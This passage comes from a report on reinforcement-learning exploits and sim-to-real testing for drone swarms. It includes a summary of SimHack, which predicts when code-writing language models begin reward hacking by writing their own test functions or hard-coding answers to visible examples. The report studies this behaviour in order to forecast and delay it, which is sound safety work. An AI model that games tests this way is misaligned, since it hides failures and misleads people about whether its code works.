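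Liu and colleagues compared their method with randomised dynamics and with two methods that adapt during operation, called RMA and HIM. They ran ten trials of each task on real vehicles. The table shows how often the team collided or ran out of time:

| Task | Randomised dynamics | RMA | HIM | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Crossing obstacles | 30% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
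| Narrow gate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Maze | 100% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Randomisation did worst overall, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it leaves a policy exposed to effects the simulator doesn't model. But the comparison changed several things at once. IDEA's controllers corrected each movement, and its vehicles waited for one another before every action. With randomised dynamics, a 0.20 m step in simulation covered only 0.134 m on the floor. A better controller might also have helped that policy a great deal.

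Randomisation can still be useful, and many of the successful drone policies used it. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) describes it as widely used but says it remains unclear how much of it quadrotors need.

### Why one patch reveals the next exploit

Training tends towards the highest-scoring behaviour it can find, so one exploit can hide others. Suppose one exploit earns 100, another 80 and the intended behaviour 60. Agents that find the first have no reason to use the second. When the designer removes the first, the second becomes the best option, still ahead of the intended behaviour. The number of exploits seen so far is therefore weak evidence of how many remain.

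According to Dharna and colleagues, box surfing and the ramp trick appeared in hide-and-seek after the designers patched endless running. They also say that the StarCraft agents began leaving their zone after shield farming was patched. The StarCraft order is doubtful, because Jakob Foerster's own account says the agents left their zone in the first experiments.

Sometimes a single patch is enough. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a reward for seeing new screens. It stayed in the first town because the animated water and flowers there kept producing slightly different images. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

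Nobody can know in advance which kind of case they have. After a patch, a team should retrain for at least as long as before and repeat all the tests, including those the earlier policy passed.

### Predicting exploits before training

All these tests need a trained policy. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict reward hacking before an expensive training run begins. They study language models that learn to write code in two settings, each with a known loophole. In one, the model can write its own test function and pass that, and in the other, it can hard-code answers to the visible examples. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks.

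SimHack does not simulate the network. For each programming problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. In simplified form, these probabilities $S_t$ change at each training step according to

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of sampled attempts and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, so a hack that succeeds on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fit both to a few completed training runs, then simulate a new training plan many times.

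Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking under eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. The median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same plan. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. They also used SimHack to pick four orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings. How often a model hacked before training did not reliably predict when hacking would take over.

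The same approach could in principle work for a swarm, with training scenarios in place of programming problems. But SimHack needs a detector for the exploit, reference runs that show how it spreads, and the same pool of problems in the new run. A swarm's designers usually lack the first two for the exploits that worry them most. For example, a hide-and-seek run that ended at ramp defence would have contained no surfing to learn from. Opponents that learn also keep changing the scenarios, so the pool doesn't stay the same. SimHack might help delay a known exploit such as double counting, but it can't predict one that nobody has seen.

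In the experiments, exploits appeared at widely different points in training, both between training plans and between repeated runs of the same plan. If a drone team sees no exploits in a short pilot run, that is only weak evidence that a longer run will be free of them.

### What military test guidance requires

The US Department of Defense (DoD) does not accept simulation as the only evidence for autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023) requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, along with realistic developmental and operational testing. According to an official DoD summary, a weapon must have demonstrated its performance, reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover an unarmed search swarm. A DoD manual (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire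 tests of systems that use AI or act autonomously.

DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on developmental testing of autonomous systems, lists Instruction 5000.61, which applies to simulations, among the governing policies. The instruction covers verification, which checks that a model does what its developers specified; validation, which checks that it matches the real world well enough for its intended use; and accreditation, the official decision to accept it for that use.

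The "intended use" matters because training pushes agents into conditions that ordinary flights never reach. A simulator validated on recordings of normal flying could meet the standard for predicting normal flying and still be wrong in the states an exploit depends on. Engineers would also have to validate the simulator in the states that trained policies visit, and repeat this as the policies change.

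Congress may add to these rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a bill approved in committee would require the Pentagon's test office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If outsiders can read it, the repository could supply some of the cases now missing from the public record. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.
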